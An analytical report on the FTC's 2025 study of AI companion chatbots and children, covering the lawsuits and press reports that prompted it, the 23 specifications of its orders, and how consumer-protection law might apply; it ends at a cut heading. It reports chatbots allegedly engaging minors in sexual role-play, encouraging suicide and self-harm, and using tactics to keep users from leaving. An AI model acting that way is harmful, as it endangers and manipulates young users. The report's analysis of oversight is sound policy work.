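# The FTC's 2025 inquiry into AI companion chatbots and its consumer-protection approach

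## What led to the inquiry: the FTC's powers and the reports of harm before September 2025

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law and helps enforce antitrust law, ordered seven companies to report on how their AI chatbots affect children and teenagers when they act as companions. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (Instagram's owner), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC said its commissioners had voted 3–0 for the orders and that the inquiry was a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. It did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Over the previous eleven months, lawsuits, press reports and state officials had alleged that such chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations or encouraged them to harm themselves.

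### Companion chatbots and their young users

A companion chatbot is a generative AI program that simulates human-like conversation and relationships. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) traces companion chatbots back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies and often became repetitive or incoherent once a user left the script. Today's chatbots use large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to produce new replies, and they can take account of what a user has said before. Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, lets people talk with characters they customize and had over 20 million monthly users in 2025, by the company's count. Replika presents its chatbot as a nonjudgmental friend, and about half of its users in 2022 had a romantic relationship with it.

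People also treat general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as companions. OpenAI has said it did not design ChatGPT to "replace or mimic human relationships". But general-purpose chatbots converse in a human tone, can recall earlier exchanges, and often discuss intimate subjects when a user raises them, so in practice they are hard to distinguish from companion chatbots.

Estimates of how many young people use chatbots depend on which uses are included. The broadest figure for companionship comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. It found that 72 percent of teens had used AI companions at least once, a figure Senator Edward Markey cited in a letter to Meta. The Congressional Research Service notes that the category may include general-purpose chatbots. Twelve percent of teens had used AI companions for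 emotional or mental health support.

People can ask a chatbot for mental health advice without regarding it as a friend. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking for such advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 brief from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. That figure includes young adults and covers AI chatbots of every kind, so it does not conflict with the 12 percent. For adults, the Pew Research Center reported in June 2026 that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice and one in 25 for companionship. All of these figures are self-reported, and the Congressional Research Service repeats the teen and adult percentages without sample sizes. They are good enough to show that the practice is common among teenagers, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many teenagers depend on a chatbot.

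The effects on users are even less certain. One 2025 study in the same review found that AI companions gave momentary relief from loneliness over a week of use, with the largest drop on the first day. Another found that lonelier people spent more time with chatbots and grew lonelier as a result. A third found that several chatbots used tactics to prolong the conversation when a user said goodbye, and that people who met those tactics stayed longer than people who got a plain farewell. Most of what researchers know comes from short studies or from the companies' own disclosures.

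### The FTC's legal tools

In September 2025 the FTC had no federal statute written specifically for chatbots. Its general power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, so a practice can fail one and pass the other.

In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) treats what a company claims, leaves out or does as deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decision. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2025) cited the anonymous messaging app NGL as a recent example in *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy*. The app's makers marketed it as using AI to create a "safe space for teens". According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, bullying was rife on the app, and the company itself sent users fake, provocative messages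 to lure them into buying subscriptions.

Unfairness requires no false statement. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), a practice is unfair if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Section 5 can therefore apply to how a company designs a product as well as how it advertises it. In its 2022 case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, the FTC objected to voice and text chat that was on by default and put children and teens in live contact with strangers. It alleged violations of Section 5 and children's privacy law, and the settlement required Epic to turn the chat off by default for young players.

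How far the agency should push the unfairness test is disputed, and Holyoak was on the cautious side. In an April 2025 speech, *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy*, she warned against stretching Section 5 and wanted unfairness claims to rest on sound economic theories of harm and reliable empirical research (Holyoak, 2025). On that view, a study has a legal use as well as an educational one. The test depends on how often an injury occurs, whether parents could have prevented it and how the product benefits other users, and in 2025 the companies held most of the data on those points.

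The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is narrower. It requires covered online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. The FTC tightened its COPPA rule in April 2025, for instance by requiring separate parental consent for some disclosures to third parties, but it did not change the age limit. Because COPPA governs data, it does not regulate what a chatbot tells a child. It also does not cover teenagers, such as the 14-year-old and 16-year-old who died in the two best-known chatbot cases.

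Speakers at an FTC workshop in June 2025 wanted to close those gaps. According to Wiley Connect's *FTC Reviews Its Approach to Kids’ Online Activity*, several panelists asked Congress to extend COPPA to children 13 and older. Speakers also urged the FTC to interpret deception and unfairness more broadly, to cover weak parental controls and platforms that fail to enforce their own rules on harmful content. That second request is in tension with Holyoak's warning in April. The speakers also conceded that stronger enforcement of existing law would probably not address many of the harms they had discussed.

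The FTC has two ways to compel companies to provide information in consumer protection matters. In a law enforcement investigation, its staff use a civil investigative demand, the agency's form of subpoena, to obtain documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. These investigations are generally nonpublic and can lead to a complaint if the Commission has "reason to believe" that a company is violating or has violated the law. The second way is an order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, known as a 6(b) order, which requires a company to file written reports or answer specific questions about its business and practices. The FTC can use 6(b) orders to study a whole industry without suspecting any company in it of breaking the law.

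Companies are legally required to answer a 6(b) order. A recipient can petition the Commission to limit or quash the order, as with a civil investigative demand, and the FTC can go to federal court if a company refuses to answer. A company that still refuses thirty days after a notice of default is liable for a penalty for each day it continues to refuse.

The two tools differ mainly in how the FTC uses the answers. *AI companion bots* (2025), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the agency usually sends 6(b) orders to five to ten firms, does not use the responses for law enforcement, and most often ends the study with a staff report that makes recommendations to policymakers and companies. The note adds that these studies can still guide later enforcement. Collecting the answers, writing the report and getting the Commission's approval to publish it often takes years.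 Lennett reported for Tech Policy Press that the FTC gave no completion date for the chatbot study.

### Lawsuits, press reports and calls for a study

In October 2024 a lawsuit blamed Character.AI for the suicide of a 14-year-old user in Florida. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) later cited press coverage of the case as one of a growing number of reports of chatbots amplifying suicidal thoughts. In December 2024 the family of an autistic teenager filed another suit, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had promoted self-harm and hinted that the boy should kill his parents for limiting his screen time. When the FTC acted, no court had ruled on whether the allegations in either suit were true. Ten days after news of the second suit, the American Psychological Association wrote to the FTC with concerns about the technology.

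Holyoak first raised the subject in her speech to a conference of privacy professionals on April 22, 2025. She said in passing that she wanted the FTC to study new technologies that might affect children's privacy and safety online, "such as AI chatbots". She did not single out companion chatbots or yet ask for 6(b) orders on chatbots.

Four days later the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the chatbots on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, the Journal's testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds in hundreds of conversations, and the chatbots, some using celebrities' voices, engaged in sexually explicit talk with them. The Journal also reported that Meta employees in several departments had raised concerns about this behavior. Meta changed its chatbots after the story appeared (Fortune,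 2025).

Meta called the testing "so manufactured it's hypothetical". By its own count, sexual content made up 0.02 percent of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days, or one response in 5,000. The objection has some force, because testers who set out to find a chatbot's limits can show what it will do but not how often it does so with real teenagers. But Meta's figure doesn't show how many minors received sexual content. In a May letter to Meta, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published, state attorneys general said nearly a billion people used the company's AI assistant each month. At that scale, even a very small share of responses can mean a large number of conversations, which only Meta could count.

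Holyoak made her request specific on June 4, at the workshop where other speakers called for a broader COPPA. She proposed a 6(b) study of chatbots that "effectively function as companions", citing reports and lawsuits in which chatbots had allegedly given young users instructions for crimes, influenced them toward suicide or violence, and role-played sexual relationships with them. She also cited reported warnings from company employees. She then noted that suicide rates among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose 62 percent from 2007 to 2021, and asked her audience to consider the correlation with screen use. This part of her case was weaker because the data end the year before ChatGPT's release. Whatever they may suggest about phones and social media, they cannot be evidence about current chatbots. Her conclusion did not depend on them, since she claimed only that a study could inform the public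 and lawmakers.

On August 14 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Global News in Canada ran the Reuters story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which quotes a rule that let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

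Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them, and that it had enforced its ban on such conversations with minors inconsistently. The Journal's tests had shown chatbots misbehaving under pressure, which a company can attribute to imperfect safeguards, whereas the Reuters document was a written rule backed by named departments. However, the standards included a caveat that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" outputs.

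The attorneys general of 42 states and two territories responded within two weeks, writing on August 25 to 13 companies, including every recipient of the later FTC orders except Snap (Instagram is part of Meta). The letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent on their behalf, quoted the Meta guidelines and referred to two lawsuits. One, against Google, alleged that a sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide. The other was the Character.AI case about the boy and his parents. The attorneys general wrote that conduct unlawful for a human is not excusable because a machine does it. They also framed the companies' duty in terms of consumer protection, writing that companies that profit from children's engagement have "a legal obligation to them as consumers". The letter proposed no specific enforcement action, but the signatories admitted that government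 watchdogs had not done their job fast enough on social media.

The next day, August 26, a complaint against OpenAI was filed in California Superior Court. *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, who took his own life on April 11, 2025, at age 16, and left behind long logs of his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Meador's summary, the complaint alleges that the boy's suicidal thinking developed over those conversations and that the chatbot encouraged it shortly before his death. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, the case suggested that the danger might not be limited to apps sold as companions. On the day of the filing, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that people turn to ChatGPT for "deeply personal decisions that include life advice, coaching, and support".

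On September 3 the Washington Post reported that chatbots imitating celebrities had sent risqué messages to teenagers on a leading AI app. The FTC issued its orders eight days later.

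## What the September 2025 orders demanded

The FTC authorized the study by resolution on September 10, 2025, the day before it announced the orders. Each of the seven companies had 45 days from receiving its order to file a written report under oath. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), a template with a blank for the company's name, contains 23 numbered demands called specifications, some longer than a page. Most answers had to cover the period from January 1, 2022, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the day the company fully complied.

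The template shows what the FTC initially asked for, which may be more than it received. The order encouraged companies to suggest narrower versions of any specification, and in a cover letter the Commission's secretary, Tabor (2025), asked each company to speak with staff by September 25 about the timing and format of its answers. Within 14 days, a company also had to list the questions it could not fully answer from its own records and name whoever held the missing information, which would matter for a company that runs its chatbot on another firm's model.

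### The aims and the recipients

The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* begins with AI's promise for growth and productivity, and commits the Commission to giving the technology "the room to innovate". It then cites media reports suggesting that some companies had released AI companions without adequately evaluating, monitoring and mitigating the possible effects on children. A companion might instruct a child in violent or illegal acts, or engage a child in obscene role-play. Children might also confide sensitive information to a companion they trust, which the company could then sell or exploit.

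In its press release, the FTC said it wanted to know what steps, "if any", companies had taken to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions, to limit children's and teenagers' use of them and the resulting harm, and to warn users and parents. It also asked how companies complied with the COPPA rule on children's data. These questions are mostly about what companies do, so the answers could show how hard a company had looked for harm but could not measure harm the company had not recorded.

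The seven recipients belong to six corporate groups, because Instagram is part of Meta. Before the inquiry began, the law firm Hunton relayed press reports that the FTC planned to question the nine largest providers of consumer chatbots. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, later told MLex (2026) that the agency had picked the firms "very selectively" so that the study would not drag on while the industry changed.

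That choice left out several companies that specialize in companions. Chai AI, Nomi AI and Luka, the maker of Replika, received the attorneys general's letter in August, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), but did not receive an FTC order. The letter also went to Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft and Perplexity, which received no order either. Among the companies that did receive orders, only Character Technologies had a business centered on companion characters. The study could therefore cover the products that reach the most teenagers and still miss practices common among smaller apps, where romantic relationships may be the main attraction.

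The FTC had made a similar trade-off in its earlier 6(b) study of nine social media and video companies. In the podcast *Social Media Data Practices, with the FTC's Jacqueline Ford and Ronnie Solomon* (Sherman, Ford and Solomon, 2024), Solomon, an FTC attorney who worked on the study, said that staff wanted a cross-section that included the largest services, and that reviewing answers from the whole industry would have been unworkable.

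The FTC may also have had a procedural reason to send orders to fewer than ten companies. Under the federal paperwork rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, putting identical questions to ten or more persons counts as a "collection of information", which can require extra steps. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2025), for example, the FTC invited public comment on planned orders to large landlords before it could submit them to the White House budget office for review. The FTC did not give this reason for its short list of chatbot companies, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

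### What counts as a companion, a child and a harm

The order defines an "AI Companion Product or Service" as a program, available through a website, app or device, that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication between the User and the program". Under the definition, a program might do this by offering, for example, "emotional support; social, educational, or professional advice or services; or entertainment".

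ChatGPT and Gemini easily fit this definition, which does not require a company to market its product as a friend or users to treat it as one. In the resolution, the FTC had described companions as simulating "human-like communication and interpersonal relationships", but the order's definition does not mention relationships. So OpenAI could not avoid the questions by replying that it had not designed ChatGPT to replace human relationships.

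The specification on usage does not require companies to separate time spent on homework from time spent with companion characters. A teenager's hour of algebra with ChatGPT would count the same as another teenager's hour with a romantic character on Character.AI, so differences between companies in time spent would be hard to interpret without their other answers.

The orders asked about children under 13 (the group COPPA protects), teens aged 13 to 17, young adults aged 18 to 24, users aged 25 and older, and any other age range under 25 that a company used in its own business. Companies had to report revenue and usage for age groups that do not overlap, which lets the FTC compare a 16-year-old's typical use with an adult's. These questions covered only users in the United States.

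"Negative Impact" is broader still. It means "any actual or potential adverse effect" related, even partly, to a product's outputs, use, design or software architecture, and it expressly includes excessive use. The definition sets no minimum severity and doesn't require proof that the product caused the effect. By contrast, the unfairness test in Section 5 requires substantial injury, so the FTC was asking companies about risks well short of anything it could sue over.

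The FTC anticipated that a company might still not regard something as harmful, so it included a second category, "Common Complaint Topics". This covers the ten subjects that users complain about most, apart from technical glitches and anything the company already treats as a Negative Impact. If many parents complained that a chatbot kept their children up at night, the company would have to report on the subject even if it disagreed with them.

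### Revenue, usage and advertising claims

The first six specifications cover the company, including its finances, its ownership, and how many employees work on trust and safety, AI ethics, testing and user engagement. The FTC could use the staffing figures to see how a company divided its staff between making the product safer and getting people to use it more.

Specification 7, on the business model, required companies to report monthly revenue and profit for each companion product, with the revenue split by age group, and to disclose "any association You have made between monetization and numerical measurements" of use. They also had to describe features that lengthen chats or make them more frequent, and provide growth plans and investor presentations. Longer conversations may bring in more money for a company that sells advertising than for one that charges a flat subscription fee. The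 answers could show whether a company had calculated the monetary value of additional use by teenagers.

Under the same specification, companies had to list the 100 most popular characters in each age group, ranked by number of users, by how often people chat with them and by chat length. A character with relatively few users might rank first for the length of its chats with teens. Companies also had to explain how they choose, design and withdraw characters, and which design choices they made to compete with rivals.

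In Specification 8, the FTC asked for monthly usage figures: active users, chats per day, minutes per chat, minutes per day and month, and the number of characters each person has talked to. It wanted the 75th and 95th percentiles as well as the median. The 95th percentile of daily minutes is the level that one user in twenty exceeds. If a service had two million teenage users and its 95th percentile was three hours a day, about 100,000 teenagers would be spending longer than that, even if the typical teenager spent ten minutes. This group would not be visible from an average. The 95th percentile would not show how far above three hours the heaviest users went, or whether the time harmed them.

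Specification 9 covers what companies told users, parents and app stores about a product's uses, accuracy, risks, data practices and suitable age. The FTC asked for the advertisements, help pages and disclosures, and for details of whom the companies targeted. It also asked for a representative sample of what the chatbots said on the same subjects. This matters because a chatbot can contradict its maker's disclaimer, for instance by claiming to be a licensed therapist. The FTC could also compare the age information given to app stores with the usage figures by age to check whether a product rated for adults had a large teenage audience.

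### Sexual content, testing and rejected safeguards

Specification 10 required companies to explain how they decided whether to allow, prohibit or change the frequency of sexually themed conversations, including for minors. They also had to describe how they trained their products on such material and how their decisions affected what minors received. This demand seems well suited to the dispute over Meta's internal standards, since the answers could help show whether a filter failed or a policy permitted the conversation.

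Companies also had to give statistics on how common sexually themed outputs were in each age group. The FTC could consider a percentage like the one Meta had published alongside the number of minors using the product and how much they used it. The order does not define "sexually themed", so each company could count these outputs differently, and comparisons between companies would need care.

In Specifications 11 to 14, the FTC asked which AI model each product runs on, what training data the company used if it built the model itself, and how the company tested it, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. It also asked for the system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's replies, for the 25 most popular characters in each age group. These prompts could show whether a company had instructed a character to discourage users from leaving or to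 treat younger users differently.

Companies had to produce their safety assessments for the first version of each product and for every materially changed version, along with the thresholds they used and the job title of whoever approved each release. From the dates, the FTC could tell whether a company had examined later versions much less closely than the first. Companies also had to explain how they detected harm after release, whether through automated classifiers, human reviewers or complaints.

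At each stage the FTC asked what safeguards a company had considered or tested, and why it had rejected them. The order calls these "Mitigation Measures", and they include time limits, parental controls, output filters and referrals to suicide prevention services. They also include adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs meant to make it misbehave, and alignment training, which pushes a model's behavior toward what its developers intend. The inquiry therefore covers how companies train their models as well as marketing and app settings. A record of rejected safeguards would be particularly useful because it would show what the company believed it could have done, and sometimes what drawbacks it expected.

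### Rules, complaints, research and personal data

Specifications 15 and 16 covered companies' rules and age checks, and set no limit on how far back the answers had to go. For each output it had linked to a Negative Impact, a company had to give the date, the user's age group and what it did in response. On a service with millions of users, that could be a very large number of records, so companies might ask to narrow the request. The answers would let the FTC compare each company's written policies with its record of enforcing them.

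In its earlier study of social media, the FTC (2024) found that most of the services claimed to have no child users because children could not create accounts. In the 2025 orders, it asked companies what they do when a user's own message indicates that the user is a child, which safeguards that triggers, and which age-verification methods they had considered and rejected. Specification 17 also requires a count of complaints indicating that a user might be under 13. Hundreds of such complaints would cast doubt on a company's claim to have no child users.

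Specification 17 required companies to produce the complaints themselves, not just totals, with identifying details removed, on subjects that include Negative Impacts, parental controls and young users. They also had to hand over "all Documents relating to concerns raised by Company employees, agents, or contractors" on these subjects. For many other questions, a company could choose documents "sufficient to show" its answer, but here it had to produce every document about these concerns. The answers could show how often warnings like those the Wall Street Journal had reported at Meta arose at all seven companies, and what managers did about them.

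In Specifications 18 to 21, the FTC asked what companies had learned about their users. "Research" includes focus groups, analyses of user behavior, outside studies the company had read, and A/B tests, which compare how two groups respond to different versions of a product. An A/B test run to increase use could contain evidence about harm that nobody had been looking for. The FTC also asked what times of day minors used the products and how many people had turned on each safety setting. A parental control that is off by default and that almost no family turns on would offer little protection, even if a company advertised it prominently.

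In Specification 22, the FTC asked companies what personal data they collect, whom they share it with, how long they keep it and what they infer from conversations. A company might, for example, record a guess that a user is lonely or depressed. The FTC also asked what data remains after a user deletes an account. In its social media study, it had found that some services responded to deletion requests by removing identifying details but keeping the data.

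### How the answers could fit together

If a company's characters sent late-night messages to bring back teenagers who had stopped chatting, the order's definition of "Output" would cover those messages.

The company's answer to Specification 12 includes a pre-launch safety assessment in which staff warned that the messages could make teenagers lose sleep and proposed turning them off for minors. Managers rejected the proposal because a trial had shown that turning the messages off reduced daily use. The answer to Specification 7 includes a growth plan attributing longer chats to the messages. Under Specification 8, the 95th percentile of teenagers' daily minutes rises from 120 to 180 after the launch, while the number of teenagers using the product each month grows from one million to two million. Under Specification 17, monthly complaints about teenagers' excessive use rise from 40 to 400,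 and the company produces a memo in which an employee asks managers to reconsider.

Complaints would have risen tenfold, but the number of teenagers doubled, so the rate rose fivefold, from 4 to 20 complaints per 100,000 teenagers. The assessment and the memo would show that the company knew of the risk. The usage figures would be consistent with the messages working as intended, although another product change that month could also explain them. The recorded reason for rejecting the safeguard would be the most important evidence. Without it, the FTC would know that use and complaints had risen together, but not that the company had kept the messages because they increased use. Even with all of this evidence, the FTC would not know how many teenagers the messages had injured.

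A company that never assessed a feature has no assessment to hand over, although admitting that would be informative. Companies may also give poor answers. In the preface to its social media report, the FTC complained that many recipients had given incomplete responses that seemed "carefully crafted to be self-serving", and that it got enough information only by threatening to go to court. In its 2025 order, the FTC warned of penalties for false reports as well as missing ones.

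### What the FTC can publish

Much of what the companies hand over may never become public in a form that identifies them. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets the Commission publish information when doing so is in the public interest, but forbids it to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information. Revenue from teenagers, unpublished test results and system prompts could fall under that ban. The FTC told the companies it would report such material only in aggregate or anonymous form.

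A company can also mark other material confidential, but under Section 21 of the FTC Act, the Commission can decide that a marked document is not a trade secret or confidential business information. The Commission must then give the company at least ten days' notice before releasing the document, and the company can ask a federal court to stop the release.

In its report on the social media study, the FTC named the nine companies it had studied but described their conduct in terms of "many", "most" or "some" of them, and warned that a given finding might not apply to every company. Jacqueline Ford, another FTC attorney on that study, told Sherman and colleagues that confidentiality restrictions prevented the FTC from reporting what specific companies were doing. A parent reading a chatbot report in the same style could learn that some companies had rejected a safeguard, but not whether the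 maker of their child's app was one of them.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve with six corporate groups than with nine companies. For example, a detailed description of a product built around user-created characters might identify Character.AI even without naming it. To avoid that, the FTC may have to omit the details that would make a finding most useful. It can still name companies when it relies on public sources, such as court filings and press reports.

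The rule against publishing a company's confidential answers does not stop other parts of government from obtaining them. Congress can request them, although the FTC must notify the company when it does. The Commission can also share confidential business information with federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it confidential and use it only for official law enforcement purposes. That provision is in some tension with Ford's statement that the FTC cannot use 6(b) material directly for civil law enforcement.

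## How the commissioners framed the harms, and what consumer law can reach

All three commissioners voted for the orders, but they gave different reasons. In the FTC's press release, Ferguson called protecting children online "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC" and said innovation was one too. He wanted the agency to consider how chatbots affect children while ensuring that the United States remained a global leader in AI, but he mentioned no particular harm.

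The *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) also began with the industry's promise, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for faster innovation and fewer regulatory barriers. Holyoak then returned to concerns she had raised in June about chatbots' conversations with young users and about warnings from company employees. She highlighted the order's questions on age groups, time spent, sexually themed conversations with minors and parental controls, most of which a company can measure or change.

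Meador opened with Adam Raine's death and quoted the family's complaint about what ChatGPT had allegedly told the boy shortly before he died. He wrote that the case "is not an outlier". One report he cited was about Nomi, a companion app whose maker received no order.

Meador's statement is the only one of the five main official texts that discusses suicide as a harm. The word does not appear in the press release, Holyoak's statement or the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, though the resolution comes closest, with a reference to "physically harmful acts". The FTC's order uses the word once, in a list of possible safeguards that includes referrals to suicide prevention services. Holyoak had raised suicide in June, when she proposed the study. The omission hardly limits the inquiry, because the order's definition of a Negative Impact easily covers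 self-harm. But a parent who read only the press release would not have learned that the deaths of teenagers were part of the background.

### Meador's two descriptions of a chatbot

Meador described chatbots in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that they "are products like any other", whose makers must obey consumer protection law, but also that the danger is "of a wholly new order" when they encourage sexual abuse or bodily injury. He contrasted them with familiar internet platforms, which have known risks and offer parental controls. In support, he cited the same Action Plan as Holyoak, but a different passage, which acknowledges that the workings of frontier AI systems "are poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain a particular output.

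The two descriptions are compatible if one is about responsibility and the other is about danger. Under Section 5, the FTC does not have to prove that a company intended harm or understood why its product misbehaved. Promising safety without understanding the product may weaken a company's legal position.

The tension is more serious for remedies. A toymaker that finds a loose part can redesign the toy and inspect the new ones. A developer can retrain a model and test how often a harmful reply recurs, but if it cannot explain the reply, it cannot be sure it has removed the cause. It might therefore be unable to guarantee that it would obey an order never to produce such replies. An order to keep minors off the product, or to stop calling it safe, would be easier to obey.

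In a November 2025 interview with MLex, Meador called the potential harm to children "particularly acute", as Miller and Kowarski (2025) reported in *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots*. But he wanted the FTC to "avoid any kind of ex ante regulation of an entire industry", meaning rules imposed in advance. His September statement likewise envisaged "appropriately targeted" investigations if the facts warranted them. However, case-by-case enforcement usually starts after someone has been hurt, and Meador himself thought the causes of the reported behavior were "far from clear".

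### One app under three laws

Suppose a company advertises a companion app as "safe for teens". Before launch, its staff posed as 14-year-olds in 1,000 test conversations, and in 30 of them the app engaged in sexual role-play or encouraged self-harm. The company launched the app anyway and did not disclose the results.

Deception is the FTC's best claim. The company made a statement about safety that would matter to parents and teenagers, and its own tests contradicted that statement. The FTC would not have to prove that the app injured anyone. The company could reply that "safe" never meant perfect and that 97 percent of the conversations were harmless. That would be a weak defense if parents understood "safe" to mean that the app would not encourage their child to self-harm.

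The FTC's 2024 case against NGL, an anonymous messaging app marketed as a "safe space for teens", is a useful precedent. The agency also accused NGL of falsely claiming that AI filtered out bullying and threats, according to Compliance Week's *FTC proposes $5M penalty for NGL Labs, founders over COPPA violations*. Ferguson and Holyoak both voted for the case. Kentucky has since used a similar theory against Character.AI. It alleges that the company misrepresented its service as safe and age-appropriate for minors and failed to disclose that its chatbots could tell children that the bots were real, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

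A chatbot's replies might themselves be deceptive. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), an analysis of how the law on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI, extends the ban on deception to hallucinations, the false statements that generative models produce. Under that approach, a character that told a teenager it was a licensed therapist could make the company liable even if its advertisements were accurate.

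However, a company can avoid much of this liability by promising less. If the maker of the hypothetical app dropped the word "safe" and published its test results prominently, the deception claim would mostly disappear, even though the app behaved the same way. If it dropped the word but withheld the results, that could still count as a misleading omission, but the FTC would have to show what buyers had assumed without a promise.

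The FTC could challenge the app as unfair even without a false advertisement, but it would have to prove more, starting with a substantial injury that the company's conduct caused or was likely to cause. If 200,000 teenagers each had 50 conversations a month, and harmful replies were a hundred times rarer in real use than in the tests, 3,000 of those 10 million monthly conversations would still include one. The FTC could argue that sexual role-play with a 14-year-old is itself an injury.

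Self-harm is harder to prove, because the injury is a later act that may have several causes. Teenagers already in distress are more likely to raise the subject and so to receive a harmful reply, but they might also hurt themselves more often than other users even if the replies had no effect. The FTC can rely on the words "likely to cause", so it does not have to prove why a particular child died, as a family suing for wrongful death must. It would still need evidence that such replies increase the risk of self-harm.

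Less visible harms, such as loneliness or dependence on a chatbot, would be even harder for consumer law to reach. In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) on the FTC's social media study, Ferguson objected to treating general emotional distress as a legal injury, noting that tort law, which governs private claims for injury, usually compensates psychological harm only in extreme cases. He was discussing targeted advertising, and had said that advertising aimed at children and teenagers was another matter, so he might not apply the same standard to a chatbot that cultivates a child's attachment. Still, his objection suggests that he would want evidence of harm more serious than sadness.

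The FTC must also show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury. A 14-year-old cannot know what the company found in its tests, and neither can a parent whom the company has told that the app is safe. The company might cite its terms of service in its defense. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that the terms of every app it examined implied that users were responsible for the model's outputs and their own safety. Such a clause would probably not help a child avoid a danger the company had concealed. A clear warning and working parental controls would be a much better defense, at least where the parent knew the child was using the app.

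The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) on NGL notes that a 13-year-old and a 19-year-old differ in their capacity to evaluate a product. An injury that an older teenager could reasonably avoid might be unavoidable for a younger one.

Finally, the benefits must not outweigh the injury, and whether they do depends on how the FTC describes the practice. If the FTC objected to offering companion chatbots to teenagers at all, the company could point to every user who found comfort or practical help. A teenager who will not talk to an adult about suicide might talk to a chatbot, and a filter that ended every such conversation could do harm. Holyoak made a similar point about anonymous apps, which can help teenagers ask where to find treatment. If the FTC objected only to launching this app without fixing a known fault, the company would have the much harder task of defending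 the benefits of not fixing it.

Ferguson drew this kind of line in the NGL case. The complaint included a novel claim that marketing an anonymous messaging app to minors was unfair because the makers knew such apps harmed minors. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he supported the claim because NGL had sent teenagers fake, distressing messages to sell subscriptions, but he rejected any general ban on marketing such apps to them. The hypothetical company resembles NGL in that its own product wrote the harmful messages, but nobody there designed them to hurt anyone. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggested that marketing a product to teenagers may not be unfair in itself, but that doing so without regard to known risks may be. This middle position would fit the facts of the hypothetical.

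Ferguson has already opposed one chatbot case. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FTC announced that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint alleging that Snap's My AI chatbot caused "risks and harms" to young users. In his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he said that the complaint's use of Section 5 was wrong and conflicted with the First Amendment. Snap said that the complaint failed to identify "any tangible harm", according to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department*. Ferguson did not detail his reasons because the complaint was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether better evidence would have satisfied him. The hypothetical company's test results would at least address Snap's objection about evidence.

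COPPA would help the least. It applies if the app is directed at children under 13 or if the company has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. An app for teenagers might not meet the first condition, and the second is hard to prove when an 11-year-old enters a false birthdate. In his statement on the social media study, Ferguson doubted that a company has actual knowledge merely because its data suggest that a user is probably a child. Direct reports are better evidence. Holyoak noted that the FTC relied on complaints from parents and school administrators in the NGL case.

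Even then, COPPA governs only data, so a company that obtained proper consent from every parent could comply while its chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with their children. COPPA also does not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17. Section 5 does protect them, but it gives their parents no right to approve an account, read messages or set a time limit. Ferguson asked Congress in 2024 to create such rights while preserving minors' privacy and their right to anonymity. Parental access could conflict with that privacy if a teenager had confided in a chatbot about trouble at home.

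### Too slow, or too intrusive

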